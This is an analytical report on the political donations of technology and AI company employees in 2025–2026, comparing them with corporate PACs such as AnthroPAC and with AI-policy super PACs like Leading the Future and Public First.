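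Election results give a rough indication of the political views of technology workers who do not donate. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reports that Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Harris. The county swung eight points toward Trump from 2020, the same as California as a whole. Many of its residents do not work in technology, but if engineers had followed Musk and Andreessen in large numbers, the county should have moved further than the state.

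Employees did become less open about opposing Trump. In 2017 Google workers walked out over immigration restrictions, and the company's co-founder and chief executive joined them. At a protest in San Jose in April 2025, Riccardi saw no technology executives, and the worker directing the march would not give a full name for fear of Trump's supporters. Employees' greater caution may have made the industry look more conservative than it was.

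Democrats had become less friendly to the technology industry by the 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quoted Michael Scherer of *The Atlantic*, who wrote that the party's turn against the companies had "defined this midterm election." There is no sign in the available records that this drove employees away. Transformer's tracker page for Google, *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations*, shows that about $255,000 of that sum, or 93%, went to Democrats. The tracker covers only AI-related races, so the split across all of Google employees' 2026 donations could be different.

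### Views on AI regulation

None of these studies measures what technology workers or founders think about AI laws. The 2017 survey of founders covered taxis, gig workers and the right to fire people. Its closest question was about self-driving cars, and founders leaned toward more regulation of those and of the other technological areas. Miklian and Hoelscher focused on ethical pressure at work and technology's effects on democracy. About 78% of the developers in their study agreed that technology products can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals, but someone can believe that and still oppose a state law on frontier models.

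We also cannot infer technology workers' views on AI policy from their party. A liberal engineer might support SB 53 because it protects employees who raise safety concerns, or might distrust any government, including California's, to oversee a technology it barely understands. The anti-establishment views that Selling and Strimling found could lead to either position.

Google employees' choice of candidates gives a better clue to their views on AI policy. Of the $274,451 they gave, 56% went to Bores and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and ran for Congress in San Francisco. But Google has large offices in New York and the Bay Area, and Short found that just over half of inventors' donations in 2014 went to local candidates. Some of the Google donors would probably have supported a local Democrat who had never written an AI bill.

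## How employees' donations differ from their companies' political spending

Google's employees gave 93% of their AI-related donations to Democrats, but the company's PAC has donated to several Republicans. On March 7, 2025, Google LLC NetPAC gave $5,000 each to the campaigns of House Republicans Brett Guthrie, Darrell Issa and Lisa McClain, according to a disclosure report published by the news site NOTUS. Guthrie chaired the committee that handles most technology bills, and McClain was one of the party's House leaders. The same day, NetPAC gave another $5,000 each to leadership PACs linked to Guthrie and McClain. Politicians use leadership PACs to fund their allies' campaigns, so a company can support the same politician twice. Senator Pete Ricketts was the only Republican who received more than $500 from Google's employees in Transformer's count.

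### Why a company and its staff choose different candidates

A company has business before Congress whoever wins the election, so its PAC gives mostly to incumbents of both parties, especially party leaders and members of the committees that write rules for its industry. It gives to gain access, meaning a chance to meet with or be heard by an officeholder or senior staff. In *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process US*, Microsoft forbids contributions in return for an official act, but says it "must engage with candidates who hold a range of views" to make progress on issues that matter to its business.

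Few engineers need meetings with committee chairs the way their companies do, so they are free to back a newcomer who will probably lose. Most individual donors say they give out of conviction, which usually means giving to one party.

Executives have both kinds of motive. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave through the company's "roughly nonpartisan PAC" instead of directly to candidates in the four years to 2024, according to Fortune. Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed lists $2.3 million from Microsoft and its executives to 301 recipients in the 2026 cycle, an average of about $7,600 each. A Democratic fund received $105,000, nearly all of it from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the Republicans' Senate campaign committee received $80,000.

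### Counts at the largest companies

The magazine WIRED examined about 125,000 donations that employees of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft made in the first nine months of 2018. According to The Hill's *Tech workers’ political donations overwhelmingly skew Democratic*, 23% went to Democratic candidates or groups and 1% to Republican ones. Another 9% went to the companies' own PACs, and the remaining 67% went to groups that WIRED classed as nonpartisan.

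About 96% of the donations with a clear party went to Democrats. The nonpartisan share looks too high. One likely reason is that some gifts were recorded under the name of ActBlue, a fundraising platform that passes small donations on to Democrats, so the records don't show which candidate they were for. Employees also gave to their company's PAC about nine times as often as they gave to Republicans. Since those PACs fund both parties, some employees who would never donate directly to a Republican were helping to fund Republicans indirectly.

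The most recent figures covering all five companies are from the 2024 presidential race. The totals in Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* and those published by India West add up to about $5.96 million for Harris and $330,000 for Trump. Harris's share was 95%, almost the same as the Democrats' share in 2018. The two shares measure different things, since WIRED's 2018 figure counts donations and the 2024 figure counts dollars, but they show no sign of a large shift to the right.

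Employees of Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple gave $2.4 million to party-affiliated candidates and causes during the 2016 election cycle, and more than 80% of it went to Democrats, according to the Benton Institute's *Tech cash skews to Democrats*. Including donations from the companies' PACs lowers the Democratic share to 60%.

The PACs must have leaned much less toward Democrats than the employees did. About 40% of the PACs' money went to Democrats if they gave the same amount as the employees, and about half did if they gave twice as much.

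### How often employees back their company's candidates

These comparisons suggest that employees ignore their employer when they choose candidates. Stuckatz tested this in *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions*, using donations by employees of public companies in all industries between 2003 and 2018. On average, 16.7% of the money employees donated went to candidates their company's PAC also supported.

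Suppose a company's PAC gives to two members of the House, Adams and Baker. In the same cycle, the company's employees give $6,000 to Adams, $4,000 to Baker and $50,000 to other candidates. By this measure, the overlap is $10,000 out of $60,000, or 16.7%. It would be the same whatever the size of the PAC's gifts, and even if the other $50,000 went to Adams's and Baker's opponents.

Some overlap would occur even if employees ignored the PAC, because well-known incumbents attract money from many kinds of donors. A simulation can estimate this baseline by repeatedly reassigning the employees' donations to candidates at random and averaging the overlap. If the invented company's simulated overlap averaged 6%, chance would explain about a third of its actual overlap. The baseline depends on how the simulation picks candidates. If it is as likely to pick an obscure challenger as the Speaker of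 the House, the baseline will be too low and the actual overlap will seem more meaningful than it is.

A comparison over time avoids much of this problem. Stuckatz followed each pairing of a company and a legislator, and found that employees gave more to a legislator when their company's PAC supported that legislator. At the invented company, employees might give Adams $5,000 in a cycle when the PAC gave Adams nothing, and $6,000 in a cycle when the PAC gave too. If Adams represented the district where the company has its headquarters, that would increase employees' donations in every cycle, so it could not explain why they gave more in some cycles than in others. But if Adams became chair of an important committee, both the PAC and the employees might give more because of the promotion, without either influencing the other.

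Stuckatz also looked at what happened when a corporate PAC suddenly changed how it divided its money between the parties. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in employees' donations at those companies with the change at companies whose PACs kept the same split. The figures below are invented.

| Company's PAC | Employees' Republican share before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
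| Moved sharply toward Republicans | 30% | 34% | +4 points |
| Did not move | 32% | 34% | +2 points |

If employees at both sets of companies moved toward Republicans, perhaps because it was a good year for the party, and one group moved two points further, only those extra two points could be due to the PAC. In the real data, employees' donations shifted in the same direction as the PAC's, but only modestly.

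### Career interest, pressure or choice of employer

There are three main explanations for why employees and their companies' PACs support some of the same candidates. Employees might have a financial interest in helping their company's allies, since their jobs and shares depend on how the company does. Managers might pressure them to give. Or people might choose employers whose politics they already share, in which case the overlap would exist even if the company didn't influence their donations.

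People's choice of employer probably explains part of the 16.7%. It doesn't explain well why employees' donations changed after the PAC's did, because a person's reasons for joining a company don't change when its PAC picks new candidates. Staff turnover could produce a shift like this, but usually slowly.

Stuckatz favors the career explanation. The overlap was strongest for powerful moderates who were valuable to the employer, as one would expect if employees were investing in their company's success. However, pressure from managers would produce the same pattern, because managers would want employees to support the politicians who mattered most to the company. Donation records are public, so an ambitious employee might give to please a manager who had never asked. Both executives and rank-and-file employees gave more to company-supported politicians. Some employees may simply hear about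 a politician they would otherwise have overlooked, because the legislator visits the office or the PAC circulates a list of its candidates.

Career interest is the best-supported explanation, though pressure remains possible. Either way, the influence is limited, since more than 83% of employees' money went to candidates whom the PAC did not support. The averages also cover every industry, so the effect could be weaker at technology companies, where employees' politics differ more from those of their PACs.

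### How employees limit what a PAC can do

Employees also influence their company's PAC, which depends on their voluntary donations. In *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, Zhao Li (2018) found that donors to PACs that seek access to politicians withheld money when the PAC gave to politicians from the opposing party.

Donors could react this way only if they knew where the money went. Li surveyed corporate PAC donors and found that they knew how their PACs divided contributions between the parties. An experiment in the same survey reproduced the pattern from the donation records. This makes the finding more convincing, because PACs often change their giving when control of Congress changes, and the records alone can't show whether a donor stopped contributing because of the PAC or because of the election.

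This finding and Stuckatz's can both be true, although in one study employees give to the candidates their company's PAC supports and in the other they withhold money from the PAC because of the candidates it supports. A Democratic engineer might give to a moderate Democrat whom the PAC supports, then stop contributing to the PAC after it funds a Republican.

Interest groups give candidates much less than the law allows. Li suggests this is partly because PACs struggle to raise more. If so, the small size of corporate PAC gifts is weak evidence for the conclusion many scholars have drawn, that contributions bring interest groups little in return. Raising money should be especially hard for PACs at large technology companies, where a PAC that divides its money evenly between the parties gives half of it to a party that receives about 5% of employees' own donations.

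### After the attack on the Capitol

The attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, provided a test of whether employees could influence their companies' PACs. That day 147 Republican members of Congress voted against certifying some of the results of the 2020 presidential election. Of 280 Fortune companies that had donated to these objectors in the previous election cycle, 87 promised to pause all political donations and 36 promised to stop giving to the objectors. Many later broke their promises or resumed giving.

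Li's *Can Employees Shape Corporate Political Responsibility in an Era of Democratic Backsliding?* examines which of 803 public companies with PACs actually withheld money. For each employee who donated to members of Congress between 2011 and 2020, Li calculated the share that went to Democrats and the share that went to Republicans who later voted to certify the election. Li then averaged these shares across each company's donors, counting every person equally so that executives' large donations would not dominate.

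The analysis compared each company's PAC before and after the attack, and with other companies' PACs in the same sector and quarter. In 2021 and 2022, the average PAC had a 49.7% chance of giving to at least one objector in any quarter. At companies where employees' support for Democrats was one standard deviation (23.3 points) higher, PACs were 36.1% less likely to do so, which would lower the chance from about 50% to 32%.

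Republican employees' choice of candidates also mattered. Where their support for Republicans who certified the election was one standard deviation (19.4 points) higher, company PACs were 17.8% less likely to fund objectors, with the probability falling from about 50% to 41%. Party preference alone would not predict this. The effect lasted into 2022, and Li found no significant difference from 2021 even though 2022 was an election year.

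If PACs care mainly about access, they should have dropped obscure objectors and kept funding powerful ones. But Li found that employees' views made more difference to whether PACs funded influential objectors, such as Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader. This is possibly because employees noticed only the gifts to famous politicians.

Companies with more employees who had supported members of Congress who voted to certify the election also tended to give less to the objectors' leadership PACs and to the Republican Attorneys General Association. Fear of losing employees' donations cannot fully explain this, because the association takes money from companies' own funds, which employees do not contribute to. Companies may have worried about hiring and morale, or executives may have shared their employees' views. The donation histories of executives and other employees both predicted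 which PACs would withhold money.

The study's main weakness is that companies with liberal employees differ from other companies in many ways, and may, for example, have more liberal customers. Li tried to account for customers' politics by checking whether each company's Twitter followers also followed Elizabeth Warren, Mitt Romney or Ted Cruz. Employees' views still predicted the PACs' behavior, but this is a crude measure. The results are good evidence that employees' views and PACs' decisions were connected, and weaker evidence that employees caused those decisions.

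Microsoft paused all political donations in January 2021, then in February ended donations to members of Congress who had opposed certifying Biden's victory, according to Bass (2021). It also let employees who did not want to fund particular candidates give instead to the Democracy Forward Initiative, which would support groups working on voting rights and campaign finance reform. The company evidently recognized that some employees were willing to give to a political cause but not to the PAC's candidates.

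### Anthropic's employee-funded PAC

AI companies began to set up similar PACs in 2026. On April 3, Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, which takes voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported that a bipartisan board would oversee the PAC.

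By mid-October AnthroPAC had raised $403,937, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026). By December 1 it had given $198,250 to 81 candidates, with $104,000 going to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. It also gave $123,500 to other political committees, including $15,000 each to the House and Senate campaign committees of both parties.

The list of recipients fits the pattern of a PAC that wants access. It includes Guthrie, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican prominent in House debates on AI. Eighteen of the 81 recipients are senators who were not up for election in 2026. They received $55,000, more than a quarter of the money for candidates, and it could not have helped them win a race that year. AnthroPAC also gave to Senator Rick Scott, one of the objectors in Li's study, five years after January 6.

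Anthropic's employees made very different choices from AnthroPAC when they gave directly. The table compares AnthroPAC's donations with the employees' gifts listed on Transformer's October page for Anthropic.

| | Employees' direct gifts | AnthroPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates supported | 7 | 81 |
| Total | $780,162 | $198,250 |
| Share to Republicans | 0% | 52% |
| Most given to one candidate | $263,000 | $7,500 |

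The two groups have no candidates in common, so the overlap at Anthropic is 0% by Stuckatz's measure, compared with an average of 16.7% at public companies. Employees gave $202,199 to Scott Wiener alone, more than AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates combined. They gave another $191,863 to Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator running for the House.

The true overlap is probably above zero, because the tracker's list of employees' gifts appears to be incomplete and a few of the missing ones may have gone to people AnthroPAC supports. AnthroPAC also had little opportunity to help Alex Bores, the employees' favorite candidate, because its earliest dated transfers to other committees are from June 29, after he had lost the primary.

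Still, many of the same people paid for both sets of donations. On Transformer's October page, 51 people had each given AnthroPAC the $5,000 maximum, accounting for $255,000 of the $360,074 listed. At least 24 of them had also given directly to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel. Another 24 people had each given AnthroPAC $2,080 in five installments averaging $416. At one installment a month, they would each give $4,992 in a year, just below the legal limit.

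These employees may see no conflict between donating to Bores and donating to AnthroPAC. A researcher could give Bores $7,000 to help elect a supporter of AI regulation, and give AnthroPAC $5,000 to help Anthropic make its case to current members of Congress. They may also have donated to AnthroPAC before they could see a list of its recipients, trusting its board to choose them.

The PAC's size still limits what it can do. Giving each of the 81 candidates $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election would have cost $567,000, considerably more than the PAC had raised by mid-October. Anthropic can't make up the difference from its own funds, although it gave Public First Action about 200 times as much as AnthroPAC gave to candidates. OpenAI has no employee-funded PAC, so the clearest political split there is between its staff and its president. Pho and Waldron reported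 that many employees rejected the president's politics in their own donations.

If Li's 2018 findings apply to Anthropic, some Democratic employees will give less to AnthroPAC now that they can see how much of its money goes to Republicans. The PAC's 2027 receipts will be the first real test, because employees will then decide whether to keep giving to a PAC whose past donations are public.

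## Donations from the staff of AI companies since 2025

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff had given about $4.3 million to AI-related candidates and committees, not counting $1 million from their chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only 8% of that $4.3 million went to AnthroPAC, and nearly all the rest went to Alex Bores, Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel and four super PACs that support AI regulation. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta gave much less, but many of them gave to the same candidates.

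| Company | Bores | Wiener | Rutinel | Pro-regulation super PACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $263,000 | $202,199 | $191,863 | $3.15 million |
| OpenAI | $86,000 | $93,000 | About $41,000 | At least $415,000 |
| Google, including DeepMind | $73,800 | $80,151 | $41,750 | $250,000 |
| Meta | $17,750 | $33,902 | $12,050 | $100,000 |

The last column leaves out Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Most figures come from Transformer's tracker, but those for OpenAI and the $250,000 for Google come from Pho and Waldron and from Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). The counts date from different months of 2026, so small differences between companies mean little.

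### Anthropic

According to Transformer's October page, 67 Anthropic employees had given directly to candidates, and 26 of them had given to all three candidates in the table. Those 26 gave 71% of the money the three received from Anthropic's staff. Bores ran in Manhattan, Wiener in San Francisco and Rutinel in Colorado, so nobody could have been a constituent of all three, but all three have a record on AI. Bores and Wiener wrote the best-known state AI bills, and Rutinel co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law. At least for this group, AI policy is a much better explanation for the donations than local loyalty.

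The other four candidates received far less. Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, who were both seeking the Democratic nomination for the same Michigan Senate seat, received $63,000 and $28,600. Three employees gave $7,000 to each of the two candidates. These donors may have wanted an ally in the Senate whichever of them won, or to stop a third candidate, Haley Stevens.

Five Anthropic employees gave almost all of the staff's super PAC money: Peter Lofgren (about $1 million), Daniel Ziegler ($790,000), Jan Leike ($600,000), Shauna Kravec ($500,000) and Nicholas Joseph ($250,000). Together they account for 73% of everything the company's staff gave. Most of the super PAC money went to Public First, but Ziegler's went to Dream NYC, which existed to support Bores and at first had no other donor.

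Direct gifts are legally capped, which spreads them more evenly, but a few people still gave a disproportionate share. Transformer's reporters counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. The mean was above $12,500 per donor and the median was $6,500. The three largest donors had given more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, or about a third of the total. Without them, the mean drops to about $9,000. At the limit of $7,000 per candidate, the largest donor must have supported at least 21 candidates, many more than the seven on Transformer's October page.

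These figures imply only about 70 donors. Anthropic employs thousands of people, so 70 would be 3.5% of a staff of 2,000 or 1.4% of a staff of 5,000. Adding people who gave only to AnthroPAC or a super PAC raises the count on the October page to roughly 180, or between 4% and 9% of staff on the same assumptions. The share of eligible employees who donated is somewhat higher, because only citizens and permanent residents may donate.

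Anthropic's staff and leadership mostly gave to the same side, since Amodei's $1 million also went to Public First. Co-founder Tom Brown is an exception. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reported that he gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee.

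### The split inside OpenAI

OpenAI employees donated to Bores while the company's president was funding efforts to defeat him. According to Pho and Waldron, 16 employees gave Bores $86,000 and 17 gave Wiener $93,000. Another $18,000 went to Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who introduced an AI security bill in 2026.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave about two-thirds of the money from OpenAI's staff. He gave $200,000 each to Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC founded to oppose Leading the Future. Fearn also counts $14,000 to Wiener and $7,000 each to Bores and Rutinel, for a total of $428,000. The $14,000 is twice the legal limit, so either the filings list a gift twice or the campaign had to refund or reassign half the money.

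Three other OpenAI researchers each gave $5,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which expected to report donations from at least three more current employees later. By contrast, Brockman was the only donor to Leading the Future listed on Transformer's June page for OpenAI.

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million of the $75.8 million that its main super PAC raised by the end of June. If each donor paid for a proportional share of the spending, about $2.7 million of the Brockmans' money was used against Bores. That is more than nine times the $286,000 that OpenAI's employees gave to Bores and Dream NYC. It is between five and six times the employees' total if their first $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which also supported Bores, is included.

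At a meeting in May 2026, employees questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with Leading the Future. On June 1, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI."

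Lehane's role makes the separation less complete than this suggests. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but had no current involvement. The June statement is compatible with this because it describes the relationship in the present tense, but it omits Lehane's earlier role.

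Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggest employees feel free to oppose their leaders. Zhao Li, who studies corporate PACs, told Pho and Waldron that a more practical reason is the workers' hard-to-replace skills, which give them more bargaining power than most employees and presumably more job security.

### Google, DeepMind and Meta

At Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, one donor also gave most of the money. Pho and Waldron counted at least $320,000 in employee donations to federal races, of which Kate Woolverton, a software engineer, gave $250,000 in a single gift to Public First.

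The few Republican donations at Google came mainly from senior people. Transformer's June page lists six donors to Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Four were executives or vice presidents, including a vice president for government affairs. Kent Walker, one of the executives, gave $3,500 each to Ricketts and Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat. None of the six appears among the donors to Bores or Wiener, and their giving resembles that of a corporate PAC.

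The $201,742 total on Transformer's Meta page is misleading because 57% of it came from two donors whose names also appear on the Anthropic page. One gave $50,000 to each of Public First's two affiliates, and the other, listed as an intern, gave a combined $14,000 to Wiener and Rutinel.

Without them, El-Sayed is the leading recipient of donations from Meta's staff, with $31,015 from 107 gifts. These gifts averaged $290, compared with about $3,300 for gifts from Anthropic's staff to Bores. El-Sayed was the most left-wing of the main candidates for the Michigan nomination, and many of these donors probably gave for reasons unrelated to AI. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, gave $1,000 to Ricketts.

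### Appeals on LessWrong

Much of the public effort to raise this money took place on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. On October 20, 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign, Eric Neyman, who had written several earlier posts about political giving, made a long case for donating to him in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). Neyman advised readers to give $7,000 that day if they could, because campaigns often announce how much they raised in the first 24 hours. Two days later, Wiener entered the race in San Francisco. In *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025), Neyman rated a donation to Wiener 75% as valuable as one to Bores on his first day.

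The rating was lower mainly because Nancy Pelosi then held the seat. Neyman thought Wiener had a 45% chance if Pelosi retired and 10% if she ran again. Pelosi announced her retirement two weeks later.

Many of the donors belong to, or work alongside, the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. Transformer found that Bores and Wiener also received money from employees of several organizations tied to the movement, including the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research and the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. AI companies often pay researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year, and many of these researchers have pledged to give away much of their wealth. Neyman stressed that the appeal for Bores was personal and did not represent the movement.

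It is harder to show that the posts caused the donations. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a later appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer gave the legal maximum after reading an essay about how cost-effective the campaign was. Anthropic's employees may have reached the same conclusion through colleagues or their own research. But their donations match Neyman's advice, including some of its less obvious parts.

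Neyman warned that because donations are public, the Trump administration might hold a gift to a Democrat against someone applying for a federal job. He argued that a small gift would carry much of the same risk but do little for the campaign, so people working on AI safety should give a lot or nothing, unless they already had recent donations to Democrats on record. This reasoning would help explain why so few Anthropic employees gave Bores small sums.

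The advice to give $7,000 instead of $3,500 had a similar logic. Bores could not spend the second half in the primary, but it would increase the fundraising total that unions and other politicians saw. Donors would get the second half back if he lost, and Neyman gave him only a 20% chance of winning, so it would probably cost them nothing. Most of the Anthropic employees who donated to Bores gave the full $7,000.

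Both posts used special donation links, and the one for Wiener would let him know that the donor cared about AI safety. Neyman also argued that donations strengthen the ties between a candidate and an issue's supporters, making the candidate more likely to prioritize that issue. The donors were backing people who already agreed with them, but some also hoped to influence what those people would do in office. Corporate PACs give for a similar reason, though they want attention for a company rather than a cause.

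### What an early dollar is worth

Donors give two reasons for contributing directly to campaigns. The first is that the campaign controls the money, and none of it goes on a super PAC's overheads. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who now leads an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that outside groups can also do "something really dumb" and damage the candidate they support. The second is that early money makes a candidate look strong, which attracts endorsements and may discourage rivals from running.

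Neyman put numbers on this for Bores:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Advertising cost of one extra vote | $300 |
| Cost of 1,000 extra votes | $300,000 |
| Chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% |
| Cost of raising his chance of winning by one percentage point | $190,000 |
| The same, if money on the first day is worth 2.5 times as much | $75,000 |
| The same, allowing for extra spending by a hostile super PAC | $85,000 |

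The 1.6% came from a simulation. Neyman guessed each candidate's share of the vote, then drew many possible results at random around those guesses. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45% of the simulated results. With about 90,000 people expected to vote, 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, so the chance of his losing by fewer than 1,000 votes is slightly higher.

The figure of $300 per vote has less evidence to support it. Neyman started with a rule of thumb of $100 per vote in a low-profile primary, for which he admitted having no good source, and tripled it because this race would be more expensive. The multiplier of 2.5 for early money came mainly from conversations with political operatives. If early money had no special value, the final cost would be about $210,000 per point instead of $85,000. Neyman thought there was an even chance that the right answer was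 between $40,000 and $170,000.

Neyman expected the opposing super PAC, Leading the Future, to spend about $2 million if donations drew it into the race, based on what a cryptocurrency super PAC had spent on congressional races in 2024. Leading the Future spent four times that amount.

In April 2026, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) lowered the estimate of what a $3,500 donation would achieve from 12 votes to about five, or about $700 per vote. This was mostly because Bores had raised more than expected and outside groups were spending so much that each extra dollar had less effect. The donation would raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, compared with about 0.04 for the same sum on the first day.

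Anthropic's employees could have contributed at most $158,000 to the primary, which would have bought about 225 votes at that price, or about 525 at the original $300 per vote. Either number could decide only an extremely close election. The argument for direct money therefore depends heavily on the endorsements and credibility that early donations are supposed to bring, and this part of the argument has the least evidence.

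Bores's defeat does not settle the matter, because Neyman had expected him to lose. Nobody can detect a one-percentage-point change from the outcome of a single race. A proper test would compare many similar candidates who raised different amounts early on, and would still have to account for strong candidates attracting both money and endorsements.

Neyman also discounted super PAC money, valuing a dollar of it at perhaps a quarter of an early direct donation of the same size. At that rate, the $19 million that groups spent supporting Bores was equivalent to $4.75 million in early direct donations, 18 times what Anthropic's staff gave him directly. A reader of Transformer raised a similar objection about the wider 2026 campaign, arguing that $880,000 in direct donations would need to be about 20 times as efficient as super PAC spending to match its $25 million, though the correct ratio is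 28. But the $25 million included spending on both sides, some of which presumably cancelled out, and an engineer deciding where to send $3,500 only needs to know which use of that $3,500 would do more good.

The largest donors at Anthropic could give to both candidates and super PACs. Once they had given a candidate $7,000, a super PAC was the main legal way to spend more on the same race. By October the staff had given four times as much to super PACs as to candidates. For Bores, the super PAC money from employees probably mattered more than their direct gifts. Ziegler and Cerón Uribe alone gave Dream NYC $990,000, equal to 40% of what it spent on him.

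### Whether donors represent their colleagues

Donors are unusual even among AI researchers. Transformer found that many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on AI safety, and people choose that work partly because they already worry about the risks. Donors are also well paid, eligible to donate and willing to have their names published. They could be a minority whose colleagues disagree with them, or the most active members of a majority that shares their views.

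In a public letter in 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta supported California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They warned that powerful models might soon help people obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers.

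The letter is better evidence than the donations in some ways. Signing cost nothing and was open to foreign employees. The letter also concerned a specific bill, whereas someone might donate to Wiener because of his record on housing. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, so its current employees who signed publicly disagreed with their employer more than a year before the 2026 campaign began.

However, the signatories chose to take part, as the donors did, and 120 is a very small share of the people who had worked at four such companies. Some signatories had already left, such as Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google. The two groups also overlap, as Leike signed the letter and later became one of the largest donors. The letter and the donations both show that each of these companies has employees who want stricter rules than their industry has usually supported, but neither shows what most employees think.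 An anonymous survey of a company's whole staff would be much more informative.

The absence of rank-and-file donors to Leading the Future is weak evidence about the views of employees who did not donate. Those who oppose regulation had less reason to give, since Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were already funding opposition to it. Others may have no strong opinion, or may dislike giving money to politicians.

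### Whether the gifts serve an employer's interest

Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future repeatedly called Bores a tool of OpenAI's competitor during the New York primary, and that his opponents made the same charge. Jack Schlossberg told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

The charge has some basis. Anthropic's employees often own shares in the company, which presents itself as the safety-conscious AI developer and might find strict rules easier to meet than its rivals would. The company also sells to the federal government, and the law bars federal contractors from making political contributions. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that restrictions on the company's gift to Public First Action prevented the group from spending it to influence elections. The money that Amodei and five employees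 gave to the super PAC Public First had no such restriction. Staff donations could therefore fund efforts to influence elections that Anthropic's own money could not, whether or not anyone intended this.

There is no evidence that Anthropic asked its employees to make these donations. "Anthropic employees make their own political donations as private citizens," a spokesperson told Transformer. The RAISE Act and SB 53 would also apply to Anthropic.

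Employees of OpenAI and DeepMind supported the same candidates, which is the best evidence against a financial motive. An OpenAI researcher who owns OpenAI shares has no financial reason to help Anthropic, and OpenAI's own president spent money against those candidates. One of these employees, Cerón Uribe, said that years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Another, the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, donated to Wiener and resigned in July 2026 over the company's contract with the Pentagon. He told Pho and Waldron that no law required AI companies to tell the federal government about serious cybersecurity incidents.

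This makes conviction the most likely motive for most of the donations to Bores and Wiener, including those from Anthropic employees. It doesn't rule out self-interest at Anthropic, because an employee who cared only about the company's success might have chosen the same candidates. A few donors at rival companies may also have hoped to work at Anthropic or had already accepted a job there.

Some gifts in state politics are harder to interpret. In *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra*, Paviour reported that a dozen employees gave Becerra $470,000 in the last weeks of the primary for governor of California. The average is about $39,200, the state's limit for a gift to a candidate for governor in a single election, so nearly all of them probably gave the maximum. In *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, Beale (2026) reported that employees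 gave more than $64,000 to state candidates and committees while Massachusetts legislators were considering new AI safety rules. California's next governor will decide whether to sign or veto the state's AI bills, so both a committed supporter of regulation and a company that wanted its views heard would have reason to give.

A business motive is more plausible for Brown's Republican donations. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) describes Brown as Amodei's "White House whisperer" and notes that Brown began giving to Republicans while Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration. His few earlier donations had not gone to Republican candidates. Brown may also have changed his mind about politics, but the timing would suit the company even if he had.

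## The super PACs that spend on AI policy

Engineers and other staff gave less than 3% of the money that super PACs in the two largest AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, raised for the 2026 elections. Venture capitalists, company leaders and a non-profit with mostly undisclosed donors gave almost all the rest. Each network has a lead super PAC, arms for each party and a 501(c)(4) group. Leading the Future spread its money over 50 federal races, while Public First put more than half of its money into one.

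### Leading the Future

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead the network. Its main super PAC, which registered with the FEC in August 2025, buys no election advertising itself. It passes donors' money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third arm, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favor data centers in mid-October 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

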